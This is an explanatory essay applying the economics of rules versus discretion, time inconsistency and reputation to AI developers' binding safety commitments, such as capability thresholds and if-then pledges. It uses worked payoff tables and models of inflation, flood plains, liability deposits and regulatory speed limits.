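# When binding precommitment by AI developers improves welfare, and when it does not

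## What a binding precommitment is, and whose welfare is at stake

A precommitment is a choice that removes a later option or makes it less attractive. A saver who locks money into a pension precommits, as does a general who burns the bridge behind his army. In artificial intelligence, the term covers promises by developers of the most capable models to add safeguards, delay release or stop development if a model proves to have a specified dangerous capability. Developers began to publish such promises in late 2023. The economic theory is much older. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government with good intentions and good information can do worse by picking the best action each time than by following a rule. Economists have since worked out when that result holds, and when a rule adds nothing or does harm.

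Discretion, the opposite of precommitment, means deciding each case when it arises, without being bound by an earlier promise. It need not be careless, since Kydland and Prescott define it as choosing whatever is best given the current situation, with a correct understanding of where the choice leads. An AI developer with discretion weighs the evidence on each finished model and may well decide to wait, so a cautious company with no rule can be safer than a reckless one with a bad rule.

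People precommit either to restrain themselves or to influence others. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe a commitment device as an arrangement that makes some of a person's own later choices harder, perhaps impossible, with no strategic purpose towards anybody else. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, wrote about the strategic purpose, arguing that the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself. A developer's promise can both restrain the company's future managers, who will have a finished model and waiting customers, and change what rivals expect the company to do. The effect on rivals might be good or bad, so a promise that works well as self-restraint can still be a mistake.

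### One threshold, worked through

A safety threshold is a stated level of capability or risk at which a developer must add safeguards, delay or stop. Holden Karnofsky helped to develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and he calls promises built on such thresholds "if-then commitments". Under the formula in Karnofsky (2024), if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay if it needs time to put them in place. His earlier primer for the Carnegie Endowment, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), examines in detail the case of a model that can guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, for which the usual example is a biological weapon.

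Karnofsky's trigger, or "tripwire", is a model that can advise a malicious person, through back-and-forth conversation, well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In his notes, he describes this person as having a college education, no deep expertise in the field, and perhaps $50,000 and six months. He defines a substantial chance as roughly anything above 10 percent.

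The test is harder to specify than the trigger. Ideally, researchers would recruit such people, give some of them the model along with basic equipment and the internet, give a control group everything except the model, and count the successes. Nobody can run that experiment, because a success would be a released weapon. Karnofsky lists substitutes in falling order of cost:

- Volunteers attempt comparable laboratory steps with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen.
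- A human expert plays the part of a future model over a chat channel. Researchers learn which steps defeat novices, and turn the transcripts into automatic questions.
- The model answers written questions in biology or chemistry that are easier than the real task.

The written questions were the most common test when Karnofsky wrote. A model that fails an easy test is probably a long way from the tripwire, but if it passes, the developer learns only that a harder test is needed. Karnofsky therefore proposes a buffer, so that the response begins when tests suggest that the capability is near, before anyone has clearly demonstrated it.

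Tests can underestimate or overestimate a model's abilities. A model may do better with different prompts, further training or extra tools, and it may do well only because it has memorised similar problems. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, METR's policy director, Chris Painter (2025), worries that companies can let an exploratory look at a model's abilities pass for an upper bound on them. Applying a threshold requires the upper bound, so testers have to raise the difficulty until the model fails.

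In Karnofsky's version of the response, the developer may deploy the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined user from getting the dangerous advice. It must also guard the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained system, so that terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain them. Anyone with a copy of the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse. A developer that cannot do these things should not deploy or even store the model. Karnofsky adds that in practice this probably means pausing development once warning signs appear.

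A policy can fail at any step from naming a dangerous ability to responding to it. If it names the ability but no test, nobody can say whether a given model has that ability. If it leaves the response open, as Google DeepMind's framework did in 2024 by matching safeguards to danger levels case by case, the developer still decides at its own discretion. A pre-registered threshold closes these gaps in principle, because the developer publishes the test, the result that triggers a response, and the response itself before it tests the model, much as medical researchers register a trial before they see the data.

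### Publishing a promise, meaning it, and being unable to break it

A developer can publish a threshold, sincerely intend to keep it, and still be free to drop it when it matters. Much of the confusion about AI safety policies comes from assuming that a published or sincere commitment is binding.

Publication is valuable even without a binding commitment, because outsiders can compare the test result with the stated threshold and notice if the threshold moves. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer emphasises three other benefits. People who disagree about how soon dangerous models will arrive can support the same policy, because it requires little beyond testing if such models never arrive. Managers can plan which safeguards they need by when, and regulators can start from a policy that has already been tried. Painter reports that companies with such a policy put more staff and money into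 security and safety than he thinks they otherwise would. None of these benefits requires that the company be unable to break its word, so the argument for a *binding* threshold has to rest on some further benefit.

Intentions give less assurance than they seem to, partly because outsiders cannot see them. The law professors Posner and Vermeule (2006) describe this problem for heads of government in *The Credible Executive*. Without a credible signal, voters cannot tell a well-motivated executive from a bad one, so they deny both the discretion they would gladly give the good one. Intentions also change. Managers who mean in January to delay a dangerous model may change their minds by November, when the model is finished and a competitor's product is on sale.

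The economic historian Douglass North, in *Institutions and Credible Commitment*, borrows a distinction from the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle between two kinds of credibility. A commitment can be sincere when made and still have neither. It has *motivational* credibility if its maker will still want to honour it when the time comes, so nobody needs to enforce it. It has *imperative* credibility if its maker cannot do otherwise, like Ulysses tied to the mast.

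A binding promise is imperative in a slightly relaxed sense, since its maker can't break or rewrite it without a substantial penalty imposed by an outsider. The limit on rewriting matters because, as North and Barry Weingast point out in PolicyEd's collection of summaries, *Credible Commitments*, rules that a ruler can readily revise have quite different effects from the same rules when he cannot. If he can rewrite property rights for his own benefit, his subjects expect lower returns on their investments and invest less. A ruler can also earn trust by behaving responsibly over time, but they say this has very seldom happened, in large part because the need for money eventually eroded the good behaviour.

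Muthoo and Shepsle (2017), in *Rules and Rule Breaking, Institutions and Institutional Change*, note that people break rules, reinterpret them and revise them. A developer whose model has just crossed the biological threshold can do the same. It can release the model anyway, decide that the test did not really show a "substantial chance" of success, or publish a new edition of its policy with a higher threshold and comply with that. An arrangement that punishes only open breach does not guard against reinterpretation or revision.

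How large must the cost be? Suppose that the developer gains *g* by breaking the promise, and that outsiders impose a cost *c* with probability *p*. If the developer cares only about expected profit, it keeps the promise against its own wishes only when

*p* × *c* > *g*.

A company will go ahead with an early release worth $500 million despite a $1 billion fine if the chance of paying the fine is one in ten, because the expected cost is only $100 million. The gain from releasing early also grows with the market, so a penalty that restrains a company today may be trivial in three years. The weakest commitments carry only a psychological penalty, and Bryan, Karlan and Nelson call these soft commitments in *Commitment Contracts*. A safety policy is close to a soft commitment if breaching it would only cause the company some embarrassment.

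A binding commitment can include an escape clause, which states a condition under which the commitment lapses or its maker may relax it, provided that someone other than the developer decides whether the condition has been met. Karnofsky suggests such a clause for cases where a developer outside the system is close to building more capable models. In the version Painter describes, a company that continues because the risk from others is already intolerable would have to notify the authorities, argue for state intervention, and be open with its employees and the public.

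### Best responses, equilibrium and hazard

What one developer should promise depends on how others will respond. Suppose two tables of diners share a small restaurant. If the other table talks quietly, diners can hear each other at a normal volume, and shouting would only strain their throats. They have to raise their voices if the other table is loud. In game theory, each of these is a *best response*, the choice that serves a party best given what the other party does. An *equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no party gains by departing alone. The restaurant has two equilibria, both tables quiet and both tables loud. Everyone prefers the quiet one, but the diners can get stuck in the loud one even if they all choose sensibly.

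If each table instead enjoyed being the louder of the two so much that it would rather raise its voice even when its neighbours were quiet, the only equilibrium would be for both to be loud. In the original restaurant, a credible promise by one table to stay quiet could make both tables quiet, because the neighbours' best response is to be quiet as well. In the altered one, the promise would just leave the quiet table unable to hear. AI developers that choose between racing (developing at full speed) and pacing (holding development back so that safety work can keep up) may be in either situation, and the same promise would have very different results in each.

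The other piece of arithmetic concerns risk over time. The *hazard* is the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. A hazard of 1 percent a month, kept up for a year, gives

1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 0.114,

or about 11 percent. (It falls a little short of 12 because each month's risk applies only if the earlier months passed safely.) Half that hazard gives about 6 percent over the year. Small monthly differences therefore add up, which is why a few months' delay can be worth a lot if the developer uses the time to lower the hazard afterwards. The delay is worth much less if the danger comes mainly from other companies that carry on meanwhile.

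### Whose gain?

A claim that a commitment is beneficial can refer to at least three quantities. The first is the profit of the developer making the commitment, and the second is all developers' combined profit. The third is welfare, the total of gains and losses to everyone affected, including developers, their customers and the people whom a catastrophe would harm. A commitment can raise one of these quantities while lowering another. The table uses invented figures for a market with two developers, A and B. The figures for "everyone else" already include the expected loss from accidents and misuse.

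| What happens | A's profit | B's profit | Joint profit | Everyone else | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No promise | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| A delays to add safeguards; B's plans do not change | 7 | 12 | 19 | 16 | 35 |
| A delays; B hurries and skimps on safety | 7 | 15 | 22 | 2 | 24 |
| Both delay, prices rise, the risk stays the same | 12 | 12 | 24 | 3 | 27 |

If B's plans do not change, A's promise lowers A's profit and slightly lowers joint profit, but welfare rises. If B responds by hurrying, joint profit rises and welfare falls. In the last row, both companies are pleased with an arrangement that works like a cartel. So a developer's enthusiasm for a common pause is poor evidence that the pause is good for anyone else, and its reluctance to bind itself is poor evidence that a commitment would be bad for others.

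The older theory mostly avoids this difficulty. Kydland and Prescott assume an agreed social objective, which their policymaker tries to maximise. Stokey (2003) explains in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that their result was surprising because bad outcomes arose even though the government was perfectly benevolent and the households were identical. An AI developer, by contrast, has its own profit to consider. A binding promise can resolve the conflict between what the company wants today and what it will want later, but does not by itself resolve the conflict between the company and the public, so a developer could bind itself firmly to something that suits only its shareholders.

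Welfare also needs a benchmark. It is easy to make a binding promise look good by comparing it with reckless development, and the fair comparison is stricter:

gain from binding = welfare with the binding promise − welfare under the best available alternative.

Discretion is one candidate for that alternative. Fischer (1988) recalls in *Rules Versus Discretion in Monetary Policy* that, before 1977, the case for rules faced the objection that a policymaker with discretion could always adopt any desirable policy. Kydland and Prescott answered this objection only for situations in which other people act now on what they expect the policymaker to do later. Outside those situations, it still largely holds.

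Stokey notes that concern for its reputation can also lead a policymaker with full discretion to choose the good outcome, provided the parties deal with each other repeatedly and are not too impatient.

Or the best alternative may be a law. One of Kydland and Prescott's examples is a flood plain where the government doesn't want people to build houses. It can say that it will never pay for levees, but people know it will protect the houses once they are built, so they build them. A law against building there solves the problem without the government having to make its threat believable. Similarly, one company's promise might add little if a statute required safeguards from every AI developer.

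Both the precommitment and the alternative it is compared with must be available. This excludes a statute that no legislature will pass before the model is finished and a binding promise that nobody can enforce.

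## First question: does the developer face a time-inconsistency problem?

A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the planner's best plan today but will not be the best choice when the time comes to carry it out. Many broken promises have other causes. A company might release a dangerous model it had promised to withhold because its new chief executive cares less about safety than the old one did, or because it never much cared about the people at risk. The best-known economic argument for binding promises concerns time inconsistency, and a promise that works well against that problem may do nothing about a company's indifference.

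Tesfatsion (1986), in *Time Inconsistency of Benevolent Government Economies*, makes a similar distinction. She suggests that abandoned plans are unsurprising after unforeseen shocks or changes in preferences, or where society and private parties want different things. The puzzling cases are those in which a benevolent government abandons its own plan despite perfect foresight, stable preferences, and no such conflict.

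### How a benevolent government does worse

*Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' account of the work that won them the 2004 Nobel prize in economics, lists the design of macroeconomic policy as the first of their two areas of achievement. The central idea is easiest to see in their flood plain example, with some invented numbers.

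Suppose households would gain 10 in total from living on a flood plain, levees would cost taxpayers 16, and floods would do 30 in damage without levees. The best outcome is that nobody builds there, for a total of 0. Houses with levees come to 10 − 16 = −6, and houses without levees to 10 − 30 = −20. But once the houses are there, a government that cares equally about everyone will build the levees, because −6 is better than −20. Households expect this, so they build, since they get the 10 while taxpayers pay the 16, and society ends up at −6.

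The government chose correctly at every step, and Kydland and Prescott stress that their policymaker takes the whole future into account. If people had expected the government to refuse to pay for levees, they would have stayed off the flood plain. But by the time it has to decide, the houses are already built, and a refusal can only hurt the people living in them.

Their other example is patents. Once somebody has invented something, the efficient policy is to let everyone use it freely. *Kydland and Prescott* (2004), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, describes a government that promises drugmakers a patent and later finds that it would do better to revoke the patent and let the price fall. The drugmakers foresee this and are reluctant to develop new drugs. Economists ask how long patents in general should last, weighing the encouragement to inventors against the cost of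 monopoly prices, and hardly anyone proposes deciding on each patent after the invention has arrived.

A safety threshold is closer to the patent example than to the flood plain example, in which the government would like to threaten to withhold help. With a patent, the government promises to forgo a later gain so that other people will do something useful now, much as a developer promises to forgo an early release.

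The general argument is short. Let π₁ and π₂ be the government's policies in two periods, x₁ and x₂ people's decisions in those periods, and S the social objective. People choose x₁ with the policy they expect, π₂, in mind. A government that waits until the second period treats x₁ as settled and picks π₂ so that

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) = 0.

A government that could fix π₂ in advance would have one more term on the left-hand side:

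(∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)].

The first factor measures how far people's early decisions respond to the later policy. The bracketed factor measures how much those early decisions matter to society, both directly and through what people do afterwards. If either factor is zero, the extra term disappears, and choosing policy afresh in each period is as good as any rule.

Kydland and Prescott contrast a game against nature with a game against rational people. Engineers can safely wait until next week to decide next week's commands to a spacecraft, because its course today doesn't depend on what they will decide. Households by a river, however, act today on what they expect policymakers to do later. Some knowledge of how policymakers respond to events is enough to cause a time-inconsistency problem, even if households can't predict policy perfectly.

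The question for an AI developer is whether anyone acts differently now because of what they expect the developer to do later with a dangerous model.

### The inflation example in numbers

Economists usually teach the problem through inflation. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, suppose that a central bank dislikes inflation but gains when inflation turns out higher than people expected, since a surprise of this kind can reduce unemployment for a while. If one of their constants equals 1, the loss in each period is

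L = ½i² − b(i − e),

where *i* is inflation, *e* is the inflation that people expected, and *b* is the benefit from each point of surprise.

The bank's objective reflects the preferences of a representative citizen. Surprise inflation is useful because taxes and unemployment benefits hold employment below its efficient level, and a surprise offsets part of that distortion. Without the distortion, *b* would be zero and the bank would not be tempted to create surprise inflation.

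Under discretion, the bank treats *e* as fixed because people have already formed their expectations. One more point of inflation adds about *i* to the loss and subtracts *b*, so the bank raises inflation until *i* = *b*. People can work this out, so they expect inflation of *b*. Inflation then surprises no one, and the loss is ½b². If the bank has bound itself to zero inflation, people expect zero and both terms vanish, so the loss is 0.

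With *b* = 4, discretion produces inflation of 4 and a loss of 8, and unemployment is no lower than under the rule. The table also includes the two cases in which people guess wrong.

| People expect | The bank delivers | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 4 | −8 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 0 | 16 |

Announcing zero inflation without a binding commitment fails, for the reason shown in the second row. If people believed the announcement, the bank could benefit its citizens by breaking its word, which would lower the loss from 0 to −8. People therefore don't believe it. Delivering zero inflation anyway doesn't help, because when people expect inflation of 4, it doubles the loss to 16. The bank has to change what people expect, but under discretion it can't do so in a single period.

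A time-inconsistency problem can be too small to be worth solving, because the gain from commitment is ½*b*² and shrinks quickly as the temptation, *b*, falls. At *b* = 1, the gain is only 0.5. Barro and Gordon (1981) acknowledge in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model* that their comparison leaves out the cost of enforcing the precommitment. If that cost were 1 in each period, the rule would produce a net gain of 7 at *b* = 4 but a net loss of 0.5 at *b* = 1.

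### A developer and the people who rely on it

Suppose a government is deciding whether to spend two years building a licensing scheme for advanced AI models. A developer promises to hold back any model that crosses its biological-weapons threshold until the safeguards are ready. The government can rely on this promise and shelve the scheme, or ignore the promise and build the scheme anyway. If the government relies on the promise, the developer later decides whether to keep it. The payoffs below are illustrative and are relative to the case where the government builds the scheme.

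| What happens | Developer | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders do not rely on the promise | 0 | 0 |
| Outsiders rely on it and the developer keeps it | 3 | 3 |
| Outsiders rely on it and the developer breaks it | 5 | −4 |

We solve such a game by starting from the last decision. Once the government has shelved its scheme, the developer gets 3 from keeping its promise and 5 from breaking it, so it breaks the promise. The government foresees this and prefers 0 to −4, so it doesn't rely on the promise, and both sides get 0.

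A binding promise changes the developer's last decision. If the penalty for breach exceeds 2, the developer prefers to keep its word, the government can safely rely on it, and both sides get 3. The developer is better off without the option to break its promise, so it would choose to give that option up. This willingness is a useful sign of time inconsistency, because a company with that problem should be asking for a penalty rather than lobbying against one.

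The government does not have to be certain that the developer will keep its promise. If the government thinks the developer will keep it with probability *q*, relying on it is worth 3*q* − 4(1 − *q*), which is positive when *q* is above 4/7, or about 57 percent. Raising the government's estimate from 50 to 60 percent could therefore change whether it relies on the promise, while raising it from 80 to 90 percent would not.

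Removing the temptation to break a promise works as well as penalising the breach. *Time Consistency*, a post on the economics blog Money and Banking, defines a time-consistent policy as one that a future policymaker has no opportunity or no incentive to abandon. For example, a legislature can ban bank bailouts, but if the alternative in a crisis is a depression, a later legislature will repeal the ban. The post therefore recommends measures such as high capital requirements, which make a bank's failure less disastrous and a bailout easier to refuse. A developer can do something similar by building its safeguards early. If they are nearly ready when the model crosses the threshold, the developer gains little by releasing a few weeks sooner. If the payoff from breaking the promise falls from 5 to 2.5, the developer will keep its word without a penalty.

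In the inflation example, the central bank springs a surprise on people to help them, whereas a developer that breaks its promise in the reliance game gains at outsiders' expense. If the developer counted the outsiders' payoff equally with its own, it would compare a total of 3 + 3 = 6 from keeping the promise with 5 − 4 = 1 from breaking it, and would keep the promise without any help. So good intentions would solve the developer's problem here, but they don't solve the problem in the flood plain or inflation examples. The reliance game combines time inconsistency with an ordinary conflict of interest, which probably makes it a better description of a company.

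People who rely on a developer's safety threshold may give up something they can't easily get back. A legislature could postpone a law, as in the example. An engineer could turn down another job because she trusts the company's policy, or a hospital could build its systems around a model because it expects the developer not to cut corners with the next one. Rivals might respond too, though they could take the promise as a reason to speed up.

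Most of the people a safety threshold protects don't change their behavior because of it. Someone who would die in an engineered pandemic has probably never heard of the threshold, and would live no differently if the company abolished it. In Kydland and Prescott's terms, ∂x₁/∂π₂ is zero for that person. The company may owe them a great deal, but its failure to protect them isn't a time-inconsistency problem.

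### Three motives for breaking a threshold

A company that drops its threshold looks much the same from the outside whatever its reason. It may be exploiting other people's reliance on its promise, its managers' priorities may have shifted under pressure, or most of the harm may fall on others and the company may never have taken it into account. Asking what the company wanted when it made the promise, and what has changed since, helps to distinguish these cases.

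When others rely on the company's promise to delay the model, its best plan on the first day is to keep the promise, because others will respond to it. Once the legislature has shelved its bill or the hospital has signed its contract, the company has the benefit whether or not it delays the model. It may then want to break the promise, even though its values and its information about the danger haven't changed. The test for this kind of time inconsistency is whether the wish to break the promise depends on outsiders having already acted.

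A change in a developer's own priorities is enough to create a time-inconsistency problem. Suppose that releasing a model immediately would earn a company $100 million more than waiting four months for safeguards, but would also cost it an expected $150 million in lawsuits and lost customers. In January its managers plan to wait, because the expected cost exceeds the gain. By November a competitor is ahead, the investors are restless, and the managers give the possible lawsuits and lost customers only half their proper weight. They now count the expected cost as $75 million, less than the $100 million gain, so they release the model. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) names shareholders as one source of such pressure to cut corners. The test is whether the managers in January, if shown the November decision, would have asked to be stopped.

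In the remaining case, the company never bore the full harm. If the gain is still $100 million, but the expected cost is $40 million to the company and $600 million to everyone else, the company wants to release in both January and November. Its preference is consistent over time. Economists call the cost to everyone else an externality because whoever causes it doesn't bear it. The test for time inconsistency is whether the company would have chosen the threshold even if no outsider could reward it for doing so.

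| Motive for breaking the threshold | When the company's interest departs from the promise | Can self-binding help? |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders have relied on it | After they have acted | Yes, and the company gains by it |
| Priorities have shifted under pressure | When the pressure arrives | Yes, if the earlier managers can bind the later ones |
| Most of the harm falls on others | From the start | Usually not, since the company has no reason to bind itself |

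The case for self-binding is clearest for reliance problems, because the developer and the outsiders both prefer the bound outcome before the game begins. The case is harder to make when priorities change, because someone has to decide whether the managers' view in January or their view in November is right. If they changed their minds only because they fear a competitor, the promise protects the company from a mistake. But if they have learned that the test gave a false alarm or that the safeguards were unnecessary, the promise enforces an outdated opinion. Before calling a change of mind a weakness, one should check whether it came from new evidence about the danger or only about the money.

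Externalities seem to me the largest part of the AI problem, at least if catastrophe is the main concern. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that AI firms capture large private gains without accounting for the full costs they impose on individuals and society. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models laboratories that each bear only part of the danger they add by moving faster. In this model, even the rule that is best for the laboratories as a group leaves out losses to everyone else.

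Self-binding cannot do much here, because a company that would lose $60 million by waiting (the $100 million gain less its own $40 million of expected cost) will either refuse to bind itself or choose a threshold it never expects to reach. The company would bind itself if outsiders paid it enough, for example if customers paid $80 million more to a developer with a strict threshold. It would then need a way to stop itself from taking their money and releasing early. But few of the people at risk from a pandemic are customers.

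### Why harm to others usually calls for an outside rule

An outside rule can make the company pay for the harm or forbid the release. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) proposes a liability that a firm must fund before it deploys an advanced system, for instance through an escrow account or a catastrophe bond. In that model, the more money the firm has at stake, the more valuable the system must be for deployment to be worthwhile. The firm has to set the money aside beforehand because nobody would be left to pay or collect if the catastrophe ended humanity.

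In the example above, suppose the company would have a 20 percent chance of forfeiting its deposit if it released early, and no chance if it waited. A deposit of more than $300 million would then make it wait, since 20 percent of $300 million is the missing $60 million. Making the company bear the full harm is unnecessary for this purpose and would require a deposit of $3 billion, which might be more than a small developer could raise.

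Regulators break promises too, so an outside rule sometimes only moves the time inconsistency from the company to the state, as the flood plain shows. But not every limit on a dangerous technology has this weakness. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a firm that may not fully account for the harm it does to society, or that stands to gain disproportionately if the technology succeeds. The firm may also know more than the regulator about the danger. Both can learn by scaling the technology up, which is risky because they can't undo it, and by waiting, which delays the benefits.

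In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the regulator sets an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the firm may scale up in each period and changes as evidence arrives. Each cap is the level the regulator would pick if it controlled the technology directly, given what it knows by then. The firm is free to scale up more slowly, and may want to, for example to keep the option of stopping if bad news arrives. They prove that if it does go more slowly, society is at least as well off as it would have been at the cap.

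This limit gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the firm knows and however lopsided its interests are within the model's assumptions. It is also the only rule with that guarantee that the regulator never has reason to replace, so the regulator does not need to bind itself. The regulator does need the power to enforce the limit. The model assumes it has that power, but a government may lack it if it can't see inside a data centre or if the developer can move abroad.

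So the harm can justify a rule that binds the developer without justifying one that binds the regulator. A government that revises its safety limits each year as the evidence improves is using discretion, which is what it should do in Koh and Sanguanmoo's setting.

### Where the analogy with governments breaks down

Lawrence White's textbook *The Theory of Monetary Institutions* sets out three separate arguments for putting a central bank under a rule. The bank may know too little to time its actions well, it may have political incentives that differ from the public's interest, or it may face the time-inconsistency problem even though its information and incentives are good. Kydland and Prescott added the third argument to the two older ones in 1977.

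An AI developer may have all three problems. It does not know precisely how dangerous its models are, and it has shareholders. The three problems call for different rules, so having all of them does not necessarily strengthen the case for binding the developer. A company that binds itself also serves its own objective, which may conflict with the public's.

Suppose a developer promises its business customers never to withdraw a model without a year's notice. As in the reliance game, the customers invest in software built around the model, and the developer is later tempted to withdraw it and push them towards something more expensive. If the promise binds, the developer and its customers each gain 3. Now suppose the model turns out to be good at helping people make weapons, and bystanders lose 8 because it stays available for the year. The binding promise still solves the time-inconsistency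 problem and raises the two parties' combined payoff from 0 to 6, but it lowers total welfare from 0 to −2.

A safety promise can also use the wrong test for danger, and making the promise harder to break would not fix that. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) credits Meta with a clear commitment to stop development if its mitigations failed, but the commitment applied only to models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. This test measures the danger a model adds to existing technology rather than the total harm. That is a reasonable approach in one respect, since withholding a model protects nobody if an equally helpful one is easily available. But it means that the first developer to release a dangerous model relaxes the threshold for all the others, even though a second supplier can still add to the danger, for instance if its safeguards are easier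 to evade.

Even a developer that makes a promise about the right danger must choose what to hold fixed. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) compares a ceiling on the monthly hazard of catastrophe with rules that fix how a laboratory divides its computing power. Nobody knows how productive safety research will be. If it is unproductive, a ceiling keeps the hazard within its limit by delaying the models, while fixed shares of computing power keep the models on schedule and leave the public to bear whatever danger remains. A company worried about its competitors will therefore prefer to promise fixed shares.

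A laboratory might also promise both a hazard ceiling and a deadline. Gan's numerical scenario takes its inputs from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that scenario, without new safety knowledge, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling. Closing that gap would take at least 17.2 months at the productivity Gan assumes, even if the laboratory put all its computing power into safety research. The deadline allows 30 months in total, so if safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as assumed, the laboratory cannot keep both promises, and a larger penalty for breaking them would not help.

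## Second question: would reputation or plain judgement do as well?

A developer can have a time-inconsistency problem and still not need a binding promise. It may keep its word because it will need people's trust again next year, or the temptation to break it may be too small to matter. A binding promise can also do harm if it makes some other problem worse, or if it mainly suits whoever is in charge when it is made. Economists have raised all these objections to the case for rules, mostly in work on central banks and taxes, and other economists have answered them.

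### Reputation

In the reliance game, the developer gets 3 from keeping its promise and 5 from breaking it. Suppose that the game happens every year instead of once, and that the government relies on the developer until the first breach and never again. The discount factor, δ, is what a payoff of 1 next year is worth to the developer today. Keeping the promise is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, while breaking it earns 5 once and 0 in every later year. The developer keeps its word if the one-off gain of 2 is no more than the future value it would lose:

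2 ≤ 3δ/(1 − δ), which means δ ≥ 0.4.

Few companies are impatient enough to fail this test. One that values next year's dollar at 90 cents would gain 2 today from a breach and lose 27 in later payoffs. On these figures, a penalty for breach would add nothing.

But one release may be worth far more than the others. If breaking the promise on that release yields *B* instead of 5, the developer needs a discount factor of at least 1 − 3/*B* to keep its promise.

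| Payoff from breaking the promise | Discount factor needed to keep it |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.70 |
| 30 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.97 |

The company with a discount factor of 0.9 keeps its word until the payoff from a breach exceeds 30. If a release would put it so far ahead that it no longer needed anyone's trust, losing that trust would not hurt it, and concern for its reputation would not prevent a breach, however patient it was.

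Reputation also fails if the developer expects no later rounds. Suppose everyone knows that the fifth model will be the last one the promise covers. The developer will break its promise on that model because it has no reputation to protect afterwards, so the government won't rely on the promise for that model. The developer then has nothing to lose by breaking its promise on the fourth model either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier model.

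An uncertain end is less destructive, but it still lowers the effective discount factor. If the company sees only a 40 percent chance that outsiders' trust will matter next year, its discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, slightly too low to sustain even the original promise. A company that expects to go bankrupt, or to be permanently overtaken by a rival, may reason this way.

The calculation also assumes that outsiders notice every breach and never forgive one. If they notice only half the breaches, the required discount factor rises from 0.4 to about 0.57. If they notice every breach but resume relying on the developer after a year, the required factor rises to about 0.67. Forgiveness is quite likely, because both sides would gain 3 a year by starting again, and a company can point to a new chief executive and a new policy.

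Even a patient developer can't be sure of establishing a good reputation. If the government never relies on promises, the developer has no reason to keep them, so the government is right not to rely on them. Brendon and Ellison (2017), in *Time-Consistently Undominated Policies*, accept that reputation may raise welfare, but say the extent is unclear because reputation games generally have many equilibria. Cooley and Smith, in *Dynamic coalitions and policy selection*, note that in one strand of this literature, economies can get stuck in bad equilibria, such as one with high inflation.

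By analogy, a developer can probably rely on reputation for routine promises, such as publishing its test results or waiting two weeks for an outside review. It would need a penalty for an exceptional model whose early release is worth more than years of trust. Even then, reputation reduces the penalty required. If a developer gains 50 by breaking the promise, one with a discount factor of 0.9 needs an expected penalty of 20 to keep its word, while one with no future to protect needs 47.

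### When the temptation is small

In Barro and Gordon's inflation model, discretion is almost certain to cause some trouble. The harm from inflation, ½i², rises very slowly at first, while each point of surprise inflation brings a benefit of *b*. The bank is therefore tempted to create some inflation however small *b* is.

Albanesi, Chari and Christiano (2003) examined whether the time-inconsistency problem survives in fuller models of the economy. Their study for the Minneapolis Fed, *How Severe Is the Time-Inconsistency Problem in Monetary Policy?*, uses two standard models, each with a benevolent policymaker who cannot commit to future policies. In the cash-credit good model, households must pay for some goods with money they already hold and can buy others on credit. In the limited-participation model, households cannot quickly move their savings when the central bank changes the money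 supply, so new money affects interest rates and lending. The researchers found no time-inconsistency problem in either model for a wide range of parameter values.

The cash-credit good model shows why a central bank might resist the temptation without a rule. If prices jump unexpectedly, the cash in people's pockets buys less at once, and they have to cut back on the goods they pay for in cash. This loss can offset whatever the surprise does for output. A small change to the earlier loss function gives the flavour of the result. Suppose each point of inflation also has an immediate cost of *k*:

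L = k*i* + ½i² − b(i − e).

With discretion, the bank now chooses inflation of *b* − *k*, or zero if *b* is smaller than *k*. At *b* = 4 and *k* = 5, it chooses zero inflation, so a rule requiring zero would change nothing. If *k* is 3 instead, inflation is 1 and the loss is 3.5, compared with 8 in the original example.

Two pieces of work limit this argument. In *Expectation Traps and Monetary Policy* (2003), the same three economists show that a lack of commitment can produce several equilibria in a standard model, including one in which inflation is high because people expect it to be. Michael Woodford argues that commitment helps even when average inflation has no bias to correct.

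Woodford's *How Should Monetary Policy Be Conducted in an Era of Price Stability?* (1999) models a central bank that does not try to push output above its normal level, so average inflation is zero with or without commitment. When a temporary shock raises firms' costs, a bank with discretion allows a burst of inflation and a fall in output, then returns both to normal as soon as the shock has passed. A bank that can commit promises to hold output slightly below normal for several more quarters. Firms then expect prices to fall later, so they raise them less today. Once the shock is over, keeping output low only does harm, so firms won't believe the promise unless it is binding. In Woodford's numerical example, commitment lowers the expected loss from 0.84 to 0.65.

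Something similar to Albanesi and colleagues' result could hold for an AI developer if releasing a model early cost it money from the first day. For example, business customers might refuse to use an untested model, or insurers might withdraw their cover. If such losses already exceed the gain from releasing early, a binding threshold would add only the expense of enforcing it. This is an inference from models of money, but it suggests estimating how strong the temptation to release early is before designing a penalty.

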